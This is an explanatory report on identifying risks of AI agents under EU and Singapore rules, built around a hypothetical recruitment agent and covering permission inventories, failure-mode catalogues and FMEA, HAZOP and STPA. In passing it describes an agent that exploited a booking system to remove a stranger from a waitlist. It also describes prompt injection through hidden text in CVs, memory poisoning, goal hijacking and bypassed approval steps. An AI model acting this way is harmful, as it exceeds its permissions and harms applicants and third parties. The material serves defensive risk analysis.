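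The permissions inventory should list what the agent's accounts allow it to do, including actions its instructions forbid. If its email account can delete messages, for example, deletion belongs in the inventory. Connected systems may also allow more than their owners intended. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. An inventory that listed only "book a class" would have missed both this action and the person it affected, who had no connection to the agent.

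The description also covers the data the agent reads and writes, including its memory, which is what it stores from one complete run on a task to the next. According to Nannini and colleagues' summary of its 2026 guidance, Spain's data protection authority wants memory kept separate between users and between purposes, with strict time limits and a way to erase it. The provider then notes whether each of the agent's actions can be undone.

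| Tool | What the agent can do | Data | People affected | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications database | Read applications, write scores and rankings | CVs, cover letters, scores | Applicants | Yes, until someone acts on the ranking |
| Web search | Send queries, open public pages | Candidates' names, text by strangers | Applicants and people who share their names | No |
| Email | Read and send messages in the hiring mailbox | Applicants' messages, the agent's replies | Applicants and other correspondents | No |
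| Calendar | See free times, create, move and cancel interviews | Staff availability, interview details | Applicants and interviewers | Partly |
| Memory | Store and reread notes about a vacancy | Recruiters' preferences, remarks on candidates | Current and later applicants | Partly |

Every web search query gives a candidate's name to the search company, and the agent cannot take it back, even though search looks like a harmless, read-only tool. Deleting a mistaken note from memory leaves any rankings based on it in place. IMDA treats scheduling as easy to reverse because an agent can rebook a meeting. Rebooking fixes the calendar entry, but an applicant may already have taken a day off work or turned down another interview. The last column therefore has to describe the effect on people as well as the record in the system.

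### How actions determine which laws apply

The provider can use the same inventory to work out which laws it has to follow. Nannini and colleagues go through eight EU laws or groups of laws, with an example of an agent that falls under each. They argue that in every case the law applies because of what the agent does to the outside world, whatever its internal design. An agent that can operate an energy company's control equipment falls under the EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services, while one that demotes posts on a social network falls under the rules for online platforms. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it affects.

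Three rows from their longer table, slightly shortened, show the differences:

| Agent | Actions | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews, drafts emails | AI Act rules for high-risk systems; data protection law (GDPR), including its limits on fully automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and debugs code, adds it to a shared codebase | AI Act transparency rules; Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into connected products |
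| Personal assistant | Drafts and archives email, schedules meetings, books travel | AI Act transparency rules; GDPR |

An agent's individual actions can make further laws apply to it. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that reads email also falls under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. The recruitment agent reads email, as the email row of the inventory shows, so the directive would apply even if the agent did not rank candidates.

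The argument is a good practical guide but slightly too strong. An agent that reads documents, ranks the senders and emails the best five is high-risk if the senders are job applicants, but not if they are wine merchants bidding for a contract. The classification differs because of the agent's purpose and the people it affects, even though its actions are the same.

According to Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 treat components that together influence a high-risk decision as a single system, including agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider would therefore not escape the high-risk rules by splitting the recruitment agent into separate agents for searching, ranking and sending invitations, even if only one of them assessed people. The inventory should cover all three agents together.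 Nugteren adds that the guidelines do not cover collective risks among agents that different companies control when no single arrangement serves a high-risk purpose.

### How code execution makes the inventory open-ended

The recruitment agent's inventory is short because each tool does a few specific things. Suppose the provider adds a code interpreter to run the sample programs that software developers submit with their job applications. The provider would add a row for "run code" but could fill in the other columns only in general terms. The data would be any file the interpreter can reach, and the people affected could be anyone whose details are in those files.

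The addition also makes the older rows unreliable. The email row lists access only to the hiring mailbox, but a program that finds a password on the same machine could send messages from another account. A program could also change the applications database directly, bypassing the tool that lets the agent write only scores and rankings. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

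Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard cause much the same problem. IMDA explains that such an agent can do anything a person could do with that computer and browser, without a tool built for each action.

For either kind of tool, the inventory must instead list the files, network addresses and passwords that the tool can reach. For an interpreter that can reach only a copy of one applicant's program, that copy is the only entry.

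### Who knows what

No single company can fill in the whole inventory. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on an agent's tools and surroundings. The AI Act requires model providers to give technical documentation to the companies that build on their models. Under Article 9, the recruitment agent's provider must then consider the model's known limitations in its own risk analysis.

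The model's provider is still best placed to solve some problems. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data. If the provider does not deal with this, every company that builds an agent on the model has to create its own safeguard.

The recruitment agent's provider knows which tools it has built and what instructions the agent receives, but it may not know how each employer sets the agent up. For example, an employer with no separate hiring mailbox might connect the agent to the personnel department's general one. The agent could then read sick notes and complaints about managers, and the provider's inventory would no longer be accurate.

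The employer made this choice, but its duties under the Act are lighter than the provider's. It has to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the agent works and assign competent people to oversee it, but Article 9 does not require it to have a risk management system. If the employer puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it, the employer becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. Adding a code interpreter might well count as a substantial modification. Connecting the wrong mailbox probably would not, although it could expose more people's private information.

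A provider can decide which settings employers may change and base its risk analysis on the most permissive combination. If that combination is too dangerous, the provider can stop employers from choosing it.

Nugteren observes that the Act gives deployers no framework for stating what they need from an agent that will work alongside other automated systems, and no standard way to check afterwards that they got it. When an employer buys an agent, the provider could attach the inventory to the sales contract, which would at least let the employer compare the listed permissions with its own set-up.

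Nugteren proposes assigning responsibility according to how much each company can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact with others and say where they have not tested this, while agent providers and deployers would be mainly responsible for testing in their own settings. This is sensible but incomplete, because companies partly choose how much they see. A provider should not be able to reduce its responsibility by keeping no record of its customers' settings.

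### What 30 agents' developers disclose

Companies further along the supply chain often have little published information to work from. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025, using public sources and correspondence with the developers. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results, protective measures and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

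For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety testing, and 23 had no information available about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card (a developer's public report on a system's abilities and safety tests) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it does not cover the tools, memory and permissions that the agent's developer added.

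Business platforms, the group closest to the recruitment agent, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. HubSpot's Breeze, one of these platforms, lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. Actions require human approval by default, but businesses can switch this off, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer has no way to inspect the model.

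A company with an empty entry may still have done testing, and it may give large customers more information under a confidentiality agreement. But the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it does not show how much specialised recruitment companies disclose.

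### Singapore's limits on permissions before deployment

Singapore's voluntary framework gives guidance to organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them from others. These organisations have the lighter duties under the AI Act. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, with a further update on 5 June. Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and lists two more factors that make failures more likely: the complexity of the whole system, and reliance on an agent that an outside company provides or operates.

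IMDA asks organisations to decide whether a task suits an agent, and then to set limits before the agent starts work. The agent should have only the tools and data it needs for the task, and should have to follow a fixed procedure where one exists. The organisation should be able to take the agent offline and contain the damage if it malfunctions. IMDA prefers using access controls to block a tool over instructing the agent not to use it.

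Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for it. Its permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and generally not exceed those of the person who authorises it. The recruitment agent, for example, would have access to one vacancy's applications and its interviewers' calendars, and would lose that access when the employer fills the job. A recruiter who is not allowed to read sick notes could not give the agent access to them, so the agent could not use the general personnel mailbox, which contains them.

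The framework includes examples that companies supplied. Dayos, which makes business software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. X0PA, a recruitment software company, requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection. The recruitment agent described here has no such checkpoint before it invites candidates, so its ranking determines who gets an interview unless the recruiter intervenes.

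On 7 October 2026, a Singaporean minister told parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, according to Chee, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents. Among other things, testers check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. They need an accurate inventory to do this. If the recruitment agent's logs show an action that is missing from the table, either the agent has exceeded its permissions or the provider has described them wrongly.

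## Catalogues of known failure modes

The inventory lists what the recruitment agent can do, but not how each action tends to go wrong. Catalogues of failure modes collect failures that developers and testers have already seen in other agents, so a provider does not have to rediscover every failure itself. They also matter legally, because under Schuett's test for known risks a provider could hardly claim not to know about a failure that a well-known catalogue describes.

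### How researchers build a catalogue and providers use it

To build a catalogue, researchers first collect cases, such as bug reports, successful attacks or traces (full records of what an agent did during a run). They note what went wrong in each case, group similar notes and define each group. Other people then test whether the definitions are clear enough by applying them to further cases. The organisers of *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, want each definition to have explicit boundaries, along with a minimal trigger that reproduces the failure and a fix that others can verify.

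A provider then goes through the entries one by one. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the June 2026 announcement of a revised catalogue, recommends asking whether each failure can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. Some answers for the recruitment agent might look like this:

| Failure mode | Can it occur? | Conditions | What would detect it |
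|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory | Yes | An applicant's email contains a remark that the agent saves as the recruiter's preference | A recruiter reviews new notes together with their sources |
| Guessing instead of asking | Yes | A web search finds three researchers with the candidate's name | A check of each publication against the dates and employers in the CV |
| Skipped file | Yes | The software cannot read a CV and hides the error | A comparison of applications received with applications scored |
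| Attack through the screen | No | The agent does not operate a computer through its screen | A new review if the provider adds this ability |

The second row resembles a test case in *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a program from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for monitoring agents. A user asked an agent to send money to Zhang Wei. The agent found three contacts with that name, assumed the user meant a colleague and paid without asking.

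The last row is marked "no" because the agent has no screen control, but a reviewer should check whether the attack would work through another tool before crossing out the entry. For example, screen attacks include text too small for people to notice, and an applicant can put the same kind of text in a CV.

### The cases behind four catalogues

A catalogue's contents depend heavily on where its authors looked. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published the first version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) in April 2025. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a catalogue for systems in which several agents work together. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) covers defects in the software around the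 model.

| Catalogue | Cases | How the categories arose | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | Interviews with developers, threat modelling (working out how someone could attack a system), tests of existing agents | Red team drafted them, other Microsoft teams vetted them | 27 failure modes, divided into safety and security and into new and existing |
| Cemri and colleagues | 150 traces | Annotators labelled the failures they saw and grouped the labels | 14 failure modes under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of results |
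| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults, sampled from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 projects | Two researchers labelled batches of 25 and settled disagreements | 34 fault types under reasoning and control, context and memory, tools, and infrastructure |
| *AgentDoG* | More than 100,000 artificial traces | Researchers chose the categories first and generated traces to match | 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes, 10 harms |

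The bug reports add failures that a tester looking for attacks has little reason to check for. Shah and colleagues attribute 155 faults to infrastructure and reliability, compared with 86 to reasoning and control. The most common root causes were data in an unexpected format (28%) and changes in outside software components (22%). One project failed to download files with Cyrillic names. Others hid errors and kept running.

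If the recruitment agent had both faults, it might fail to open a CV with a Cyrillic file name, hide the error and give the applicant a low score for an apparently empty application. Applicants who write their names in the Latin alphabet would not have this problem, so an ordinary bug could disadvantage people by national origin.

Shah and colleagues also looked for symptoms and causes that often occur together. Wrong times, for example, typically came from faulty conversions between date formats. These links do not prove causation, but a provider can use them to decide where to look first if the agent invites candidates at the wrong hour.

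The sample is limited to popular open-source projects in one programming language, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. It also contains only problems that someone reported and fixed. An unfair ranking produces no error message, so it would rarely appear in such a collection.

AgentDoG's cases are even less useful for finding missing categories. Its developers picked one risk source, one failure mode and one harm for each trace, and had language models write a matching story. They then discarded about 48% of the traces, some of them because the content did not fit the labels. The resulting data cover the categories the developers had already thought of well, but are very unlikely to include a failure outside them.

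### Whether people use the categories in the same way

A provider cannot count failures or compare them with another company's if two reviewers put the same failure under different headings. Cemri and colleagues tested this on 15 traces, which three annotators labelled. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

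If two annotators would agree on half of their labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94%. That is high, but it was measured on only 15 traces, by people who helped to develop the definitions and so understand them better than an outsider would. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces. Its kappa with human annotators was lower, at 0.77, so failure counts from the larger collection are less reliable.

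Outside users have interpreted at least one MAST entry in different ways. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes entry 2.4 as an agent withholding information from another agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as agents settling on different interpretations of a shared target. Anyone comparing the two teams' counts for entry 2.4 would be comparing different failures.

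A run can succeed even when it contains a correctly labelled failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* measured how often agents approved faulty work. With GPT-OSS-120B, this happened in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. The failure is worth looking for, but a provider that counted every occurrence as a harm would overstate the danger.

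In December 2025, Cemri and colleagues worked with IBM on a use that suits MAST better. They used it to label traces of agents handling IT problems, because a success rate alone does not show where the agents fail or how to fix them. A recruitment provider could label its test runs in the same way and find, for instance, that most failures involve missing checks, which better web search instructions would do little to fix.

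Microsoft relied on expert review and did not measure agreement. Shah and colleagues measured agreement when they selected and classified software projects, but settled differences over the faults themselves by discussion. They checked the finished catalogue by surveying 145 developers, who rated the fault types' relevance at 3.97 out of 5 on average. Most respondents (84%) said the catalogue covered the faults they had met. Others wanted more on coordination between agents and on errors of meaning, which the software does not register as errors.

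Automatic labelling works especially poorly for failure modes. The AgentDoG team built a test set of 500 artificial traces, half of them unsafe. Four language models labelled each trace, and people reviewed all 227 on which the models disagreed about safety, plus a fifth of the rest. The best specially trained classifier matched the risk-source label in 82% of unsafe traces, but the failure-mode label in only 32%. General models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the failure-mode label in 14% to 22% of them, though newer models may do better.

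Part of the problem is probably that the categories overlap. An agent that obeys an instruction in a CV has failed to check what it read, acted without confirmation and reasoned badly. The scheme has a separate category for each of these failures but allows only one failure-mode label per trace. A provider that wants to sort its logs automatically should therefore check a sample of the labels by hand before relying on the counts.

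### What Microsoft's revision added after a year of testing

Microsoft's two versions offer a rare test of completeness, because the same team came back to its list after twelve months of attacking working agents. The first version was largely a forecast. The revision added seven categories to the original 27:

| Added category | What happens | Closest entry in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plug-in or tool description from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Malicious functions |
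| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's final goal | Agent compromise |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and another agent believes it | Agent impersonation |
| Visual attack | Hidden text or images on a screen steer an agent that operates a computer | None with a specific focus on screens |
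| Session contamination | False information early in a session influences later steps | Memory poisoning |
| Plug-in protocol abuse | An attacker exploits the standard ways of connecting agents to tools | Malicious functions |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | None |

Some additions reflect new technology and draw on cases that were not available in April 2025. According to Microsoft, researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in 2025 in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, appeared in January 2026, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plug-ins, some of which stole passwords while posing as trading bots.

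New technology does not explain all seven. Agents already worked through long sessions in 2025, so someone could have contaminated a session then. Goal hijacking mostly subdivides an existing category, but the distinction can still matter because a reviewer who looks only for a compromised agent may miss one that works normally towards the wrong goal.

The team reports that its tests confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others, but does not identify the falsified ones in the announcement. Of the predicted attacks that the tests confirmed, prompt injection through outside content was the most reliable way into a system, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning. One successful injection can plant an instruction that the agent retrieves in later sessions. The tests also showed that human approval steps are often easy to bypass.

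All seven new categories describe attacks or information that helps an attacker, as one would expect from a red team. The year of testing therefore provides little evidence about the other half of the catalogue. The first version included unfair allocation between users and the amplification of bias, both of which matter greatly in recruitment. Their entries did not grow, but that may be because few people were looking for these problems.

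The revision proves that the first list was incomplete, but it does not show how much is still missing. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate this. MAST is also incomplete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) studies agents that keep their own private information instead of sharing a workspace. Some of their failures, such as never discovering what another agent can do, are missing from MAST. Three of MAST's modes, including loss of the shared conversation history, do not arise in this setting. If candidates start using their own AI assistants to arrange interviews, the recruitment agent's provider will need entries from both lists.

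### Separating causes, events and harms

Risk lists often include "prompt injection", "unauthorised disclosure" and "privacy violation" as three separate risks. They may be three stages of one risk, in which someone plants an instruction, the agent discloses data, and the disclosure violates a person's privacy. If so, a provider that counts them separately overstates the number of problems and may protect against the wrong stage.

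*AgentDoG* criticises flat lists on these grounds and assigns each case a risk source (where the danger came from), a failure mode (what the agent did) and a real-world harm. It also objects to treating security and safety as separate kinds of failure, as Bryan and colleagues do, because an attack on a system can end in harm to a person. Bryan and colleagues' 27 entries include "incorrect permissions", which is a cause, and "bias amplification", which is much closer to a harm. They have a separate list of eight effects, but loss of knowledge appears in both.

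Banks have long separated causes, events and impacts when they record operational losses. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) applies this practice to agents. An event can have several causes and impacts, but each incident is assigned one primary event so that it isn't counted twice. The entries in security lists such as OWASP's count as causes.

Suppose the recruitment agent's risk register contains the three entries above. The corrected version has one row:

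| Cause | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV tells the agent to reply with the other candidates' scores | The agent emails their names and scores to the applicant | Interference with the other candidates' right to privacy |

The provider can now ask what else, besides hidden text, could cause the agent to send one applicant's data to another. A recruiter might give a vague instruction, or the agent might confuse two applicants with the same surname. A filter for hidden text would not prevent either of these errors. An email tool that blocks messages containing another applicant's data would prevent the disclosure in all three cases.

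The same cause can also lead to a different event. In another AgentDoG case, a CV contained an instruction to ignore the earlier content on the grounds that automated validation had succeeded, and a recruitment assistant scheduled an interview. This case needs its own row because the email restriction would not have prevented it and it harms applicants who might otherwise have had the interview.

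Drawing the boundaries between categories still takes judgement. Politano calls a forbidden action "unauthorised execution" if an attacker triggered it and "autonomous policy violation" if the agent did it unprompted. Reviewers would then need to know the cause before naming the event, which defeats part of the purpose. It is simpler to give the action one name and record the attacker under causes. AgentDoG has a similar overlap because it lists flawed reasoning as both a risk source and a failure mode.

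Separate columns also make a catalogue easier to update. *AgentDoG 1.5* (May 2026) keeps the three dimensions and adds categories for particular kinds of agent. For OpenClaw, these include bypassing an approval and sending a message through the wrong channel; for coding agents, they include destructive file changes. It also narrows some older categories to fit each setting instead of replacing them, so results for different kinds of agent remain comparable at the top level.

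### European lists of hazards and risk sources

Annex A of the draft standard prEN 18228 gives about five pages of examples of hazards and the related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms, according to the contents list from iTeh Standards. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but adds no requirements. A provider cannot treat the examples as a full list, because clause 6.2 requires it to identify the hazards of its own system.

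The row about the candidates' scores fits easily into this format. The hazard is an agent that reads strangers' text, has access to every candidate's scores and can send email. The risk scenario is the sequence of events from the hidden text to the sent message. The hazardous situation is that a stranger has the scores, and the harm is the interference with the candidates' privacy.

European standards bodies have also planned a separate checklist of AI risks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, September 2026) derives a list from the AI Act itself. It splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, each classified by four raters. Only 27 directly addressed a risk source specific to AI, while 40 prescribed processes and 20 prescribed documents.

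The raters also named the risk behind each requirement that they considered AI-specific. Two researchers merged their 107 labels into 40 risk sources and kept only those they could trace to the legal text. The sources fall into three groups:

- data and its management, such as unrepresentative data or wrong labels
- interaction between people and AI, such as excessive trust in the system's output or the lack of a stop function
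- technical weaknesses and cybersecurity, such as poor accuracy or manipulated training data

All 18 requirements in Article 9, the article on risk management, are about process, so it contributes no risk sources. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act leaves providers to identify the specific risks, and that the 40 sources are only a minimum. Agreement on the main classification was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was lowest, at 0.61, on whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, the decision the list depends on. The raters had similar technical backgrounds and worked for the same institution, so lawyers might have judged some requirements differently.

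For the recruitment agent, the list is a useful reminder to check for biased data and for recruiters who accept every ranking. It is much less useful for risks specific to agents, because none of the 40 sources specifically concerns how an agent chooses tools or orders its steps. "Insufficient accuracy" could cover an email sent to the wrong person, but the phrase is unlikely to remind anyone to check for that.

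### Whether checklists narrow attention

The main criticism of checklists is that people stop looking when they reach the end. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed a related effect in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Participants estimated how often each branch would be responsible. Some saw a version that left out several major causes, including ignition faults, but it looked complete and they did not know that anything was missing. They should have assigned the missing causes to the branch for all other problems. Judging by the answers of people who saw the full diagram, that branch should have received about 47% of failures, but it received 14%.

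An agent's provider is in much the same position. A catalogue with 34 categories looks thorough, and a reviewer who has answered every question has a record of the work. The provider also has a commercial reason not to look further, since each additional failure costs money to investigate. Microsoft calls its revised catalogue "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and Schnitzer and colleagues give a similar warning about theirs, but such warnings are unlikely to change how a busy company uses a list.

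Without a list of known failure modes, each provider depends on the experience of its own staff. A small recruitment company may employ nobody who has heard of memory poisoning, and its engineers are more likely to think of crashes than of discrimination. A shared minimum list protects job applicants from these gaps in knowledge. It also lets an employer ask competing providers about the same failures and compare their answers, which is difficult if each provider uses its own categories.

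The provider's team can reduce the narrowing effect by listing failures from the agent's inventory before consulting any catalogue, and then using several catalogues to find what it missed. The catalogues should draw on different kinds of evidence, because adding a second list of attacks to Microsoft's would probably reveal fewer new failures than adding the list of software faults. If the team marks an entry as irrelevant, it should record which feature of the agent makes it so, because that feature may change. For example, "no screen control" is no longer a valid reason once the provider adds a browser that the agent can operate.

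## Deriving failure modes from the agent's design

A catalogue contains only failures that someone has already recorded. Engineers in other industries also work out possible failures from a description of the system, taking its parts, information flows or commands one at a time and asking how each could go wrong. The main methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

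The methods are easiest to compare on a single action. The recruitment agent sends a rejection email to every applicant who ranks too low for an interview, unless the recruiter has moved the applicant up. Nobody reads the email before it goes out, and it cannot be recalled.

### FMEA: scoring the failures of each part

An FMEA team lists how each component or step of a system can fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. The US Army first used the method in 1949 and Ford brought it into car-making around 1970, according to *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021).

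The team scores each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem, so a high score is bad. Two rows for the rejection email might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects an applicant whom the recruiter has moved up | The agent confuses two applicants with the same surname | The applicant loses the chance of an interview | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
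| Names the wrong vacancy | The agent mixes up two similar job titles | The applicant has to ask which application the email concerns | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |

Teams traditionally multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deal with the highest numbers first. In this example, a lost job opportunity and a confusing email would get equal priority.

Multiplying the scores is misleading because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose each step on the occurrence scale stands for a threefold increase in frequency. A cause scored 6 then arises 27 times as often as one scored 3, but the multiplication counts it as only twice as often. Wrongful rejections would then do more total damage than confusing emails only if each rejection is more than 27 times as bad as a confusing email, which can't be determined from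 the two scores of 168.

When the scores are multiplied, good detection can also offset high severity. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares a failure scored 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection with one scored 2, 6 and 10. Both give 120, although the first threatens someone's life and customers would hardly notice the second.

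### What the car industry uses instead

The American trade body AIAG (2019) and its German counterpart VDA replaced the risk priority number in a joint handbook. Teams now look up each combination of scores in a table that gives an action priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. For a high priority, the team must either improve the controls or document why the current ones are adequate. For a medium priority it should do one of these, and for a low priority action is optional. In Barsalou's example, the threat to life gets a high priority and the barely noticeable defect gets a low one.

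In the version of the new table that Anackovski and colleagues reproduce, both of the recruitment agent's rows are medium priority. The wrongful rejection would become high priority if the team raised its severity from 8 to 9 or its occurrence from 3 to 4. On the car industry's scale, a breach of the law has a severity of 9, so the priority could depend on whether anyone on the team thinks that a wrongful rejection might be unlawful discrimination.

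Switching from risk priority numbers to action priorities affects the order of the work more than the amount. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared the action priorities with a common rule of acting on every risk priority number of 100 or more. Teams that acted on both high and medium priorities would have as much work as under that rule.

### Failures that FMEA misses

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits faults in the software around the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI by linking each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. The paper's failure modes include tools that time out and interfaces that change without warning, as well as failures of planning and action in agents.

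Barsalou points out that FMEA does not consider failures that result from several events occurring together. This weakness matters a great deal for agents. Suppose the recruitment agent's email tool times out one evening. The agent sensibly saves the list of unsent rejections in its memory to try again in the morning. Overnight, the recruiter moves one of those applicants up. The agent still sends that applicant the rejection because it is working from the saved list.

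An FMEA would have a row for the timeout, but the team would probably write "emails arrive a day late" as the effect and give it a severity of 2. The recruiter's change would not appear in the table because it is not a failure.

### HAZOP: guide words for each flow of information

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP to examine plants pipe by pipe. They combine a short list of guide words with each flow, so "no" and "coolant" prompt them to ask what happens if the coolant stops. In an agent the flows consist of information. Two of them matter most for the rejection email:

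| Guide word | The email, from agent to applicant | A change in the ranking, from recruiter to agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | The applicant hears nothing and keeps waiting | The agent rejects someone whom the recruiter moved up |
| More | The email also contains another applicant's scores | The recruiter adds a passing remark about a second applicant, and the agent treats it as a decision |
| Other than | A different applicant receives the email | The agent applies the change to another vacancy |
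| Early | The email goes out before the recruiter has looked at the ranking | The agent is still scoring, and its final ranking overwrites the change |
| Late | The applicant has turned down other work while waiting | The agent has already saved its list of rejections |

The last entry in the right-hand column covers the overnight failure that the FMEA missed. The "early" entry for the email shows a gap in the design. Nothing makes the agent wait for the recruiter, so it could send rejections within a minute of ranking the applicants and still be working as designed.

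Not every guide word suits every step. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applied the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value to each step of a robot-assisted procedure. For purely logical decisions, "early" and "late" did not produce distinct hazards. The same would apply when the recruitment agent chooses whom to reject, though timing matters a lot when it sends the email. Many of the "value" problems in the mammography study came from wrong settings or thresholds. An employer could cause a similar problem by typing 5 instead of 50 as the number of applicants to keep.

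The guide words describe deviations from a baseline, which also has to be defined. *EHAZOP (2024)*, an ethical version of the method for an assistive robot, uses the user's expectations as the baseline, so "never" means that something the user expected does not happen. For a recruitment agent, it would make sense to include applicants' expectations. For example, applicants may expect a person to have read their application, even though that was never part of the design.

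HAZOP's main weakness is that the team examines only the flows in its diagram. When the recruitment agent cancels an interview, the calendar may automatically notify the applicant, who could reasonably take this as a rejection. A team studying the email flow would miss that notification. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP for a coding agent because the method assumes well-defined steps, each with a clear intention, and does not account for an adversary.

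### STPA: working from losses to causes

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control and do not always start with a broken component. An analyst begins with the outcomes to prevent and works back to the commands that could produce them.

#### Step 1: losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned would find unacceptable. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies losses by listing everyone the agent affects, asking what each person values, and defining a loss as the violation of any of those values. Applicants, for example, value a fair chance and privacy, so the losses are an unfair rejection and the disclosure of private information. A loss need not involve physical injury, and *E-LENS* (2025) gives loss of fairness as an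 example.

The analyst then looks for hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, which is closer to what the draft European standard calls a hazardous situation. One hazard is that an applicant still under consideration believes the employer has rejected them. This covers both the calendar notice and the email, because either can create that belief.

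The hazard can be restated as a constraint that the system must not tell applicants they have been rejected while they are still under consideration. Carlucci and colleagues add two more constraints for each hazard, one for detecting and leaving the dangerous state and one for recovering after a loss. Here, the system would have to detect a mistaken rejection while interview slots remain, and the employer would need a way to reopen the application afterwards.

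#### Step 2: who controls what

The analyst draws a diagram of the people and programs that give commands and the feedback they get about what happened. In a hiring system, for example, the employer chooses the agent's settings. The recruiter assigns the agent a vacancy, changes the ranking and can pause the agent. The agent controls what applicants receive, and applicants reply to the hiring mailbox.

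An applicant rejected by mistake will probably write back to ask why, but the drawing shows that the agent reads that mailbox. It may reply that the decision is final, and the recruiter will then never hear of the complaint. Carlucci and colleagues list a similar hazard for their coding agent, in which only automated components filter critical feedback before it reaches a person.

Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. A thermostat's process model is a single temperature. The recruitment agent's is whatever text it is working from, including old notes. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA for trained systems, because those steps no longer correspond neatly to parts that an engineer designed.

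#### Step 3: unsafe control actions

For every command, the analyst asks the same four questions:

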